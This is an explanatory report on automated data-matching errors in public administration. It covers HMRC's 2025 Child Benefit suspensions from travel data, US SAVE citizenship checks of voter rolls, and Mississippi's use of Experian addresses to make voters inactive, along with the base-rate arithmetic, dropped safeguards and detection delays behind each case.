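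Suppose a mother in Belfast flies to Málaga on 1 July, then two weeks later flies to Dublin and drives home across the border. The Home Office has no data from Dublin airport, so on 23 September she appears to have been in Spain for 12 weeks. The same happened to people who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the scheme used only flight data until the end of 2025.

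Cancelled trips caused the same error. *'Deeply troubling'*, a report by the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, describes a woman whose trip to a wedding in Norway fell through, another who was in intensive care with sepsis on the day of her flight, and a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families often cancel at the last moment because of illness, so these errors tended to affect people who already had other troubles. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had not booked a trip at all. HMRC told her she had moved to Spain, though she had no passport and had never been there.

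### The safeguard that HMRC dropped

The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. HMRC therefore designed a check against its own payroll records, which employers submit through the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax system. If a claimant had kept working in Britain during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case before contacting them.

The Digital Economy Act 2017, which allowed the data sharing, required a pilot. Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. The payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people and eventually found 61% of them ineligible.

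In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff held a workshop to plan the wider rollout. HMRC had meant to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not yet available, so it hired temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, because a pension can look like a wage and a company director may draw a British salary while living abroad. The workshop participants considered this too hard for beginners and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, where it could help only people who had already lost their payments. HMRC was now asking claimants to prove that they lived in Britain, although it held payslip data that would have settled the question for thousands of them.

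John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs a vaguer reason in January 2026, saying that HMRC had moved the check "to streamline the process", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

HMRC also changed the letter for anyone whose records showed a trip to the European Economic Area. Some people who move there keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new form ran to 14 pages and had 73 questions instead of 14, and HMRC sent it to all of these travellers without testing it first. A mother back from a fortnight in Spain had to answer 27 questions about her partner.

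The third change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office matching for the rollout covered five years. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent's family cancelled a holiday in Portugal in October 2023 because of illness, and that HMRC wrote to her about it on 15 October 2025. A 12-month search would probably have missed the cancelled trip. The five-year search also picked up parents who had been abroad before their child was born.

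The cross-government board that oversees data sharing under the Act recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board that the process had changed since the pilot. It regarded the payroll check as an internal matter, and the rules did not clearly require it to report changes made after a pilot, though the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major ones. HMRC had no single official responsible for the scheme, and its internal auditors later found that staff had made key decisions at too low a level and without a formal risk assessment.

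### How much the missing check explains

To compare the two stages, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
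| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible or removed, in total | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The rollout looks much less accurate, but HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, after the problems emerged, to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The auditors agreed that this probably made it easier to be counted as eligible. The restored payroll check was also simpler and more generous to claimants than the original. Some people who had left may therefore count as eligible, and nobody can tell how much of the fall from 54% to 38% came from worse targeting.

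If HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, it would have avoided stopping payments to at least 5,327 families. But it would still have stopped payments to most of the other 8,829, for whom the check found no clear evidence of a job or HMRC settled the case by other means. The check cannot help people who are self-employed or out of work. Even in the pilot, which used the check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them.

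HMRC probably thought that share was smaller when it decided to expand the pilot. An August 2025 government press release, *Child Benefit action to save 350 million from claimants abroad*, credited the pilot with removing 2,600 people, which would be 71% of the enquiries. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Subtracting 14% from 2,600 leaves about 2,240, close to the auditors' figure.

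### Suspending first or asking first

In both stages HMRC stopped the payment on the day it opened an enquiry, then wrote to ask for evidence within a month. It told the auditors that it did the same in similar small exercises and that the law lets it suspend payments when a claimant's eligibility is in question. It also thought the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims justified the approach.

That argument depends on the rate. At 61%, £61 of every £100 that HMRC suspends would have gone to people who should not have it, and £39 to people who should. In the 2025 rollout the proportions were reversed. A pound-for-pound count also leaves out what happens after a mistake. HMRC can refund an entitled family but may struggle to recover money from someone who has moved abroad, which is a fair reason to act early. But a family living on the payment may miss its rent before the refund arrives.

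Asking families before suspending their payments would have cost HMRC little. An average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and would receive about £170 a month at the 2026–27 rates. One more month of payments to the 9,300 families whom HMRC eventually found ineligible would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the rollout saved. By suspending payments first, HMRC withheld about £2.5 million from entitled families for each month the suspensions lasted.

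HMRC stressed that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries and suspend payments. But the staff who approved suspensions no longer checked the payroll records that could have contradicted the match, so their approval offered little protection.

### Ten weeks to discovery

HMRC opened fewer than 2,000 enquiries from the end of July to mid-September. It then raised the weekly number from 268 to 5,240 over six weeks. When the increase began, only about 1,000 families had reached the end of their one-month reply period.

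Officials realised in mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants rose and MPs passed on complaints. Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) also dated the discovery to mid-October in a written answer, *Child Benefit*, and said HMRC told ministers in late October. By then The Detail and the *Guardian* had published their first reports. HMRC restored the payroll check on 29 October and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. By mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments automatically, and it offered the telephone route to everyone else.

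| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection latency | About ten weeks, from the start of August to mid-October |
| Response time | Two to four weeks |
| Repair time | 76% of eligible cases closed by mid-November, 93% by the end of December |

These times are among the shortest of any case so far, but the scheme was growing so quickly that between 5,600 and 10,200 of the 23,794 suspensions still came after the discovery, depending on which day counts as the discovery. HMRC opened more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October than in any other.

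The error was easy to notice because families missed the money at their next payment and the letter gave the supposed fact behind the decision. A woman who had never been to Spain could tell at once that the record of her moving there was wrong, whereas a person who has just lost health cover may not know which record is wrong. Even so, Pearson took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive.

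HMRC eventually counted 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, of which 744 (90%) concerned people who were entitled to the benefit. Many of the families had flown from Belfast and returned through Dublin, a pattern that a local reporter could recognise from a few calls. Benefits advisers, by contrast, had not heard of the checks. In October, one wrote to HMRC to ask whether they existed, because journalists were asking about them.

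HMRC's own indicators were less useful. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and money saved but had no target for how it treated claimants. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, although HMRC had taken more than 22,500 calls about the rollout by February. An MP asked whether compliance staff had raised the wrongful suspensions in their weekly reports. Tomlinson replied that weekly reporting was in place and that HMRC did not routinely publish the contents.

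The ten weeks also leave out the pilot, which began in March 2024 and already had most of the same weaknesses. It stopped payments to 1,411 entitled people, but no one raised a public alarm. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that probably only about 140 of the pilot's cases were in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. The weakness in the data came to light 19 months after the pilot began.

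### Why the published counts disagreed

In November 2025 HMRC said that 3,673 families had proved eligible. A month later the figure was 14,994. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that it reached 17,048, or 71% of the total, in January. It fell to 13,700 in March. In a letter to the committee dated 2 September 2026, Marks (2026) gave corrected figures for each month.

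| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 (27 July) | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

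HMRC's early figures for eligible families were too high because they included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's March letter. The press had accurately reported figures that HMRC itself got wrong.

The early share of ineligible claims was misleading for a different reason. HMRC could close an eligible family's case after one telephone call, but people who had left the country usually did not reply, and HMRC closed most of their cases only in January and February. In November and December, ineligible claims were 4% to 5% of all enquiries, which critics took as the scheme's success rate. Marks told the committee in January to expect a final share of between 30% and 50%.

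HMRC's count of 9,500 ineligible claims for April 2026 also differs from the auditors' 9,010, because the auditors treated as undecided 507 decisions that HMRC was reconsidering. After reconsiderations, the July figure was 39%.

Neither set of totals separates people who were shown to have emigrated from people who never replied. Marks said in January that the claimants in the 5,600 cases then open had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left. In Medicaid, a failure to reply was weak evidence, because people often did not know that their cover was at risk. It is stronger evidence here, because a family still in Britain would probably have asked after several months why the money had stopped. But the 9,300 may include some people who were ill or could not manage the forms.

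### What back pay did not repair

HMRC backdated the payments, so entitled families got their money back in full. It did not record how long each payment took to reinstate, so it cannot give an average wait. Families told reporters about suddenly losing income and facing demands to repay money they had been entitled to. Some had to hand over medical records and months of bank statements to prove that they lived at home, and a later apology could not undo that loss of privacy.

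HMRC restored Pearson's payments a week after she called, but its decision could not correct the Home Office data that recorded the trip to Spain. She also contacted the Home Office, worried that somebody had stolen her identity.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, roughly one in 280 of the families whose payments it had wrongly suspended. They received about £63 each on average. Claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the total, like the number of complaints in the earlier cases, is a poor measure of the harm. HMRC nevertheless cited the low total as a sign that the harm was limited.

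### The case for the scheme and the 2026 redesign

Even in the most critical accounts, about 9,300 families were receiving money that HMRC found they were not entitled to. HMRC estimated that Child Benefit fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, with unreported moves abroad among the main causes. It argued that travel data allowed it to contact fewer than 2% of families, while the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its claim regularly. Based on the pilot's results, it expected to save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government usually expects.

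The £60 million saved in the rollout probably includes years of future payments that HMRC assumes it would otherwise have made, because it comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, more than four years of payments for one child. It is less than half the £128 million that HMRC first assumed for the year. The National Audit Office still concluded that HMRC should not be deterred from using such data, provided it managed the risks.

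HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, then writes to the claimant, who has a month to reply while payments continue. If there is no reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before it decides. The new form has 15 or 18 questions, and people who were away for less than eight weeks can sign a declaration. HMRC also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and it excludes Northern Ireland residents who left through the Republic.

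At first HMRC opened at most 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked every one. It raised the limit to 100 in late April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, according to Marks. That is more than twice what those limits would have allowed, so HMRC must have opened cases much faster in the summer. The scheme has since moved into normal operation.

Of the roughly 650 cases that HMRC had closed by then, almost half were ineligible. Marks compared this with 39% in the 2025 rollout, but that figure includes 5,327 families whom the payroll check would now remove at the start. Without them, it would have been about 50%. On these early results, HMRC is no better than it was in the rollout at telling emigrants from holidaymakers among the people it contacts. The ineligible share may rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who do not reply. The main improvement is that entitled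 families now keep receiving payments while they answer.

Advice groups still had doubts about the new letters. One told HMRC that a month was tight because HMRC's post could take weeks to arrive. Another wanted the letter to ask whether the family had travelled at all.

Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period, which is the kind of change that happened by accident in 2025. They propose to exclude anyone whose absence ended before the claim began, and to avoid investigating a family twice for the same reason. Neither rule would exclude a parent who cancelled a holiday several years ago. The payroll check should remove her case if she is an employee, but if she is self-employed, she will have to explain to HMRC that she never took the trip.

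## Citizenship checks of American voter rolls, 2025–2026

In 2025 the American government expanded a search tool for immigration records so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. By September 2026 the tool had checked more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens. In the places researchers could examine in detail, at least one in five of the flagged people was a citizen. Federal files may show that a person arrived as a foreigner but not that they later became a citizen, just as HMRC's travel data could lack a family's return.

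### Why SAVE can take a citizen for a noncitizen

The tool, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), is about 40 years old. The government created it so that public bodies could check whether an immigrant qualified for a benefit, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security, now runs it. SAVE has no list of citizens. According to the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026), it queries other federal databases, whose entries may be wrong or out of date.

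SAVE, the federal system for checking immigration status and citizenship, used to be of little use to election officials. They had to pay for searches, run them one at a time and supply an immigration number that people do not give when they register to vote. A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune describes how this changed. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data within 30 days. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) added Social Security records, which cover most Americans, so a state could search with all or part of a Social Security number and upload its whole voter roll at once. A USCIS official told activists on a video call that his staff had tested and released the new version in two weeks.

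SAVE first checks the citizenship entry in the Social Security file. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and the old entry may stay in the file. If the entry shows a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it does not always find all the government's records on a person. The most accurate citizenship records are in the department's own files, which SAVE could not search without the immigration number.

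Some citizens have no naturalisation record. A child who moves to the United States as a permanent resident can become a citizen automatically through a parent, but government databases may still list the child as a permanent resident. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS counts this among the most common errors, along with errors involving people who were citizens at birth but were born abroad and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2018 report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that warned of both problems long before the expansion.

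### One Texas voter, from match to reinstatement

Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalised. In late October 2025, Texas announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of the more than 18 million people on the state's voter roll, including Nel. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports his case.

The state sent the names to the counties, which wrote to the voters. Under Texas law, a voter who gets such a letter has 30 days to prove citizenship before the county cancels the registration, according to KERA News (2025). Nel did not reply in time, and the county removed him. He then renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and got back on the roll. He voted in the primary and runoff elections of spring 2026.

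A removed voter in Texas can also bring proof of citizenship to the polling station and be reinstated at once. Anyone who learns of the error and has the papers can therefore fully reverse it up to and including election day. But a voter who never saw the letter may first learn of the removal at the polling station, carrying a driving licence but with the naturalisation certificate at home.

The state could have settled many of these cases from its own files. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the proof of citizenship that people show it. The secretary of state's office did not check those records before sending out the names, saying it was not an investigative agency. Some counties requested the records, and in December Travis County learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship.

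The state did not make the same request until 4 May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. The department finished its review on 16 June, three weeks after the runoff, and on 29 July the state told counties to reinstate the citizens identified in the review, without asking those voters for anything. The first county officials learned of the errors within about two months, and the state took another seven to order a correction. As with HMRC's payroll check, officials acted against people before using the evidence that could have cleared them.

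### What the searches found

The published totals grew quickly. The February count below is the sum of figures announced by individual states. The March count comes from *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), a FactCheck.org article. The last two are federal figures, and the government gave the September one to the Supreme Court, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

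| Reported in 2026 | Registrations searched | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (seven states) | About 35 million | About 4,200 | 0.012% |
| March | About 49 million | About 10,000 | 0.020% |
| April | More than 60 million | 21,000 | 0.035% |
| September (26 states) | More than 65 million | 28,635 | 0.044% |

The share flagged rose more than threefold. This may be because the figures cover different states or were counted differently, since a state that has already removed mistaken flags will announce a lower number.

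USCIS also reports an accuracy rate to Congress, which it lowered from 99% to 98%, according to The Washington Times. The rate covers only the manual checks that USCIS makes when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. It cannot describe the whole search, because a 2% error rate among 60 million voters would mean 1.2 million mistakes.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of the flags on 7 December 2026. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The think tank thinks the true share of citizens among those flagged is probably higher. Its detailed data came from four jurisdictions (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*).

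Texas arrived at nearly the same figure. By September 2026 the state had confirmed that 578 of its 2,724 flagged voters, or 21%, were citizens (Contreras, 2026, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*). In February, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune had found a share of just over 5% in results from 97 counties. The share rose because officials had since looked at more evidence on the same flags.

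County clerks in Missouri discovered the errors sooner because they recognised names on the lists. Brianna Lennon, who runs elections in Boone County, received a list of 74 voters. The second person on it had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from a member of her staff. The state had told counties to bar flagged voters from voting while it checked them. About 70 clerks protested, and in January 2026 the state sent shorter lists. Boone County's list fell from 74 voters to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. USCIS had meanwhile gained access to passport data, which is more up to date for some people born abroad.

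### Denton County's 84 flags

SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, north of Dallas. Staff got a clear answer about 26 of them, so any conclusion about the group depends heavily on the people staff never heard from.

| Group | Voters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proved that they were citizens | 12 | Wrongly flagged |
| Had stated on the registration form that they were not citizens | 14 | Correctly flagged; election workers had registered them by mistake |
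| No clear answer | 58 | Removed if they sent no proof by the deadline |

The 12 proven citizens account for 14% of all the flags but 46% of the flags that staff resolved. Between 14% and 83% of SAVE's flags were wrong, depending on how many of the 58 people with unresolved flags were citizens. Frank Phillips, the elections administrator, followed the state's instructions and removed those who did not reply, but told reporters he suspected that most were citizens.

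In Maricopa County, Arizona, SAVE flagged 137 people, and the county attorney's office investigated the 60 who had a voting record. It found that 52 were citizens and 8 were not, according to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026). This 87% error rate is probably higher than the rate for everyone flagged, because noncitizens rarely vote and the group with voting records therefore likely includes a larger share of citizens.

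The search also found people who should not have been registered. The 8 in Maricopa had each voted at least once in 16 years, 3 of them in the 2020 presidential election, when about 2.1 million people voted in the county. Texas referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting for investigation, and prosecutors charged 7 people in one county with voting illegally. Besides the 578 citizens and 117 referrals, Texas flagged about 2,000 people, nearly three-quarters of the total. They include noncitizens who never voted and people who never answered.

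### The arithmetic of rare conditions

A citizenship check that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when few people on the roll are noncitizens. Suppose a roll of 10 million names includes 1,000 noncitizens, and a check flags 90% of them and 0.02% of citizens. It flags 900 noncitizens and about 2,000 citizens, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

In general,

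*share of flags that are correct = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f),*

where *p* is the share of noncitizens on the roll, *s* the share of them that the check finds, and *f* the share of citizens it wrongly flags. If *p* is very small, even a tiny *f* can outweigh it. With 100 noncitizens on the roll instead of 1,000, the same check would produce 90 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones, so about 4% would be correct.

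SAVE does better than the check in this example. The Bipartisan Policy Center's figures imply that SAVE wrongly flags about one voter in 25,000. A fifth of its flags are still wrong, because the noncitizens it finds are also rare, at no more than about one voter in 7,000.

Utah reviewed 2,069,640 voter registrations and identified one noncitizen, who had never voted, according to *Utah reviewed its voter rolls for noncitizens. It found one* in Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. The review also flagged hundreds of other records.

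The formula also shows that officials can remove many wrong flags, and lose few correct ones, by comparing the flags with a second source that has different gaps, such as licence records or passports. St. Louis County's list may be an example. It shrank by four-fifths after the federal government gained access to passport data, but Missouri did not say what prompted the change.

### Why silence proves little

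Most of the voters removed in Texas lost their registrations because they did not answer a letter. A missing reply is evidence of ineligibility only to the extent that noncitizens are less likely than citizens to reply. In the example above, suppose that 90% of the 900 flagged noncitizens and half of the 2,000 flagged citizens do not reply. Then 810 noncitizens and 1,000 citizens (55% of the total) lose their registrations for not replying.

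Citizens have many reasons not to reply. The letter may go to an old address or look like a scam, and some people will need more than 30 days to replace a lost document. A cancelled registration has no noticeable effect on a voter until the next election, so even months of silence are weaker evidence than they were in the Child Benefit case.

Texas had previously counted voters who did not answer a notice as noncitizens. Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state had removed 6,500 noncitizens from its rolls, but according to The Texas Tribune, officials had removed only 581 as noncitizens, and the rest had not responded. Nel was a citizen who did not answer in time, and when the state ordered citizens reinstated in July, it assumed that there were others like him.

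### The department's defence

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He denied that the launch was reckless or untested. In his view, SAVE identifies the people whose citizenship it can verify, and the state must decide what to do about everyone else. Christina Adkins, the Texas elections director, said that most of the SAVE data matched the state's licence records.

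SAVE is also much more precise than what Texas had before. In 2019 the state used its own data to flag 95,000 registered voters as possible noncitizens, then abandoned the effort because thousands were citizens. SAVE flagged 2,724. The Bipartisan Policy Center considers it useful as a first screen, because it can confirm the citizenship of nearly every voter without requiring anything from them, but a poor basis for final decisions.

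Some states did not treat a flag as a question to investigate, which is a problem for Broderick's defence. Missouri barred flagged people from voting before checking their cases. Texas left the investigation to the counties, and clerks said the state gave them little guidance, so some sent letters without checking anything. Each body could say that another was supposed to verify the match. Broderick also said that flagged voters are referred to the department for possible criminal investigation, so the consequences went beyond the voter roll.

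The department has claimed to find far more noncitizens on voter rolls than its own search supports. In July 2026 it announced that it had found 250,000 on the rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, almost nine times as many as SAVE had flagged in 26 states by September. The department had not disclosed its method by late August, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026).

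### The 90 days before an election

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to finish any programme that systematically removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. The deadline is meant to leave time to correct mistakes. A wrongly removed voter has to receive a letter, find documents and get back on the roll, and officials have to handle everyone else doing the same.

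The Texas case shows that 90 days leaves little time to correct errors. The state took 86 days from requesting licence records to instructing that people be reinstated. It gave that instruction 97 days before the November election, a week before the protected period began.

The Act lets states remove people during the 90 days if they ask to leave the roll, have died, or have lost the right to vote through a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. Officials may also remove someone based on information about that particular person. The main disputes are over what counts as "systematic" and whether the rule covers noncitizens at all. Republican state officials and the Trump administration argue that it does not, because it protects people who were properly registered and noncitizens were never properly registered.

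A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2014, in a case about Florida's use of SAVE before the 2012 election. It noted that the Act's list of exceptions does not mention noncitizens. A practical objection is that on the day of removal, officials know only that someone has been flagged, so exempting noncitizens would in practice exempt flagged voters, including the citizens among them.

Both disputes arose in Virginia in 2024. On 7 August, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, the governor ordered daily checks of the voter roll against people listed as noncitizens in motor vehicle records. Flagged voters had 14 days to reply to a letter. In October a federal judge found the programme systematic and ordered the state to restore more than 1,600 registrations. Virginia argued that each removal was individual because it began with something the person had submitted to the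 motor vehicle office. On 30 October, six days before the election, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order without giving reasons, so neither dispute was settled. Citizens who had been removed could still register again on election day, as Virginia law allows.

Instead of removing flagged voters that year, Iowa told poll workers to challenge them when they arrived. Officials had flagged more than 2,000 people using outdated licence records, and a court let the checks continue, according to Democracy Docket.

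### The courts and the November 2026 election

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded version of SAVE in a case brought by the League of Women Voters and others. She ruled that the government had no authority to pool the data and had violated privacy law, the Social Security Act and the rules for administrative decisions. The department had published the required notices about the new system only after the plaintiffs sued. Another federal judge soon ordered the department to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana, which had earlier settled with the government.

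On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend Sooknanan's ruling while the appeal continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority reasoned that her order prevented checks on individual voters, which are lawful even in the last 90 days before a federal election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

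The order came too late for new mass removals before the election on 3 November, because the protected period had begun on 5 August. Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling* (2026) explains that the administration could resume checking whole rolls after the election. Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the campaign had not led to enough removals to affect the results.

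Small numbers of citizens may still have lost their vote, but the number is unknown. Election results don't record removed voters who went home from the polling station without casting a provisional ballot, which officials count only after confirming eligibility. They also don't record those who read the letter in 2025 and decided not to vote. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a Republican case for allowing removals close to an election, and its ruling could shorten the time that people like Nel have to get back on the roll.

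## Credit-bureau addresses and inactive voters in Mississippi, 2024–2026

In July 2025 Mississippi's secretary of state gave all 82 counties estimates of voters' addresses from the credit bureau Experian. Counties used them to look for voters who appeared to have moved and marked many of them inactive, which takes a voter's name out of the regular poll book. Some had not moved. State law requires officials to mail one notice to each voter they make inactive, and counties often sent it to the same wrong address that had caused the mistake.

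An inactive voter is still registered, unlike the Texans whose counties cancelled their registrations. She can vote on a paper *affidavit ballot*, called a provisional ballot elsewhere, which officials review after the election. Mississippi's defence of its system depends largely on that ballot.

### What Experian estimates

For years Mississippi used Postal Service records to identify voters who had moved. Those records include a move only if the person files a paid change-of-address notice, which many people never do. House Bill 1310, a state law in force since January 2024, allowed officials to act on any "reliable information" that a voter had moved. The law's examples were all government sources, and it set no standard for judging other sources.

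Secretary of State Michael Watson, a Republican, used the law to buy access to TrueTrace, an Experian product that debt collectors use to find people. According to Mississippi Today's *Secretary of state turned to unverified credit data to check voters' addresses*, TrueTrace collects several possible addresses for each of 245 million consumers from loans, rent payments, credit files and other records. It then picks a "Best Address", where the person is most likely to be reachable. Experian told the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, that this often matches the person's home, but added, "we don't verify residency".

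A debt collector needs an address where someone will answer and loses little by trying the wrong one first, but an election official needs to know where the voter lives. Jordan Jones Higginbotham, a student at the University of Mississippi, had moved her registration to her college town, but Experian still listed her in her home county, which may have been a good address for a debt collector. One Voice, a voting-rights group, received reports that people who work or do business across the state line were at greater risk, perhaps because much of their spending is in another state.

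### Thomas Minor and the house in Tchula

Thomas Minor has lived in Itawamba County all his life, and at the address on his voter registration for the last eight years. Experian's data linked him to a house in Tchula, about 160 miles away, a town he said he had never heard of. County officials marked him as an inactive voter in August 2025. Mississippi Today's *Secretary of state's push to use unverified addresses from credit agency* covers his case.

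The circuit clerk, who registers the county's voters, posted the notice to Tchula, and two months later it came back as undeliverable. On 10 March 2026 Minor went to vote in the congressional primary before a long shift, but his name was missing from the poll book. Poll workers told him to use an affidavit ballot, which he had never done. He filled in the papers they gave him and handed them back, believing that the ballot itself would come by post. He had already left when he realised that nobody had given him one. It was the first election he had missed in 12 years, and he learned the cause a couple of days later.

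The county sent the notice to the credit-bureau address, so it could reach only people who didn't need to dispute it. If a county flags 1,000 voters, of whom 900 have moved to the address in the data and 100 have not moved, letters to that address reach the 900 and miss the 100. A second letter to the address on each voter's registration would reach the 100 and cost another 1,000 stamps.

The returned envelope also suggested that Minor did not live in Tchula. Election offices usually treat returned mail as a reason to doubt the voter's registered address. Virginia, for example, flags a voter for checking if mail from the election office comes back, according to *What Happens When a Voter Moves?* (Alcorn, 2026), a review of state rules for the MIT Election Lab. That makes sense if the office wrote to the registered address, but Minor's letter went to the Tchula address from Experian. If the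 clerk mailed it in August, the county had this evidence about five months before the primary.

Two other voters caught the problem before voting. Higginbotham, who always checked her status online before voting, did so a week before the 2024 primary. Heather Williams of Starkville checked two weeks before the 2026 primary because a Democratic voters' league had emailed her a warning. Experian had linked her to an address she had left years earlier. The clerk's office reactivated her the same day.

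### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

The state first tried the data in early 2024 in Lafayette County, home of the University of Mississippi, with funding from the Election Assistance Commission. Some of the county's election commissioners found that Experian had the wrong addresses for members of their own families. Laura Antonow, one of the commissioners, said that they told the secretary of state's office. They also stopped relying on the data alone and considered how recently a person had voted in the precinct. The county commission still made Higginbotham inactive.

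| Date | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lafayette County finds wrong addresses in the data | The county, which says it told the state |
| December 2024 | Experian's contract disclaims the accuracy and reliability of the data | The state, which signed it |
| August 2025 | A federal study of the trials lists the quality and timeliness of the data as its first concern | The state, which took part |
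| March 2026 | Voters complain at the primary, and Mississippi Today confirms wrongful inactivations with county officials | The public |
| April 2026 | Mississippi Today publishes the contract's disclaimers | The public |
| October 2026 | Voting-rights groups report 230,107 inactive voters, one in nine | The public, days before the general election |

Secretary of State Watson wrote in a February 2025 column, *Mississippi's Election Integrity Updates*, that after the "success of the pilot program" he had signed a contract covering every county. Nguyen, in *Inside the secretary of state's $50,000 deal to use Experian's unverified information*, found that the contract paid for 1.9 million checks, nearly one for every active voter. The contract cost more than three times as much as a year of Postal Service data.

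Mississippi had reason to be careful with Experian as a supplier, because it had sued the company in 2014 over errors in its credit reports, including wrong addresses. Experian denied the allegations, and in 2016 it and the two other big credit bureaus agreed to pay the state more than $7 million.

If Antonow's account is right, the state had heard about the wrong addresses before it sent them to the other 81 counties, so detection latency for the statewide scheme was zero or less. Even so, the state may not have known that officials would make voters inactive because of those addresses. The secretary of state's office did not answer repeated questions about whether it had known of wrongful inactivations. Reports of them were public by the end of March 2026, seven months before the general election.

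### Why the warnings changed little

Three organisations handled each address, and each expected another to check it. Experian disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy in its contract and says decisions about voters belong solely to election officials. Watson's office trained the counties and ran the computer system they used, but said it had no direct oversight of the commissioners. The commissioners received addresses that the state had publicly described as reliable. Missouri and Texas had a similar gap in responsibility between the bodies that passed on citizenship flags and those expected to verify them.

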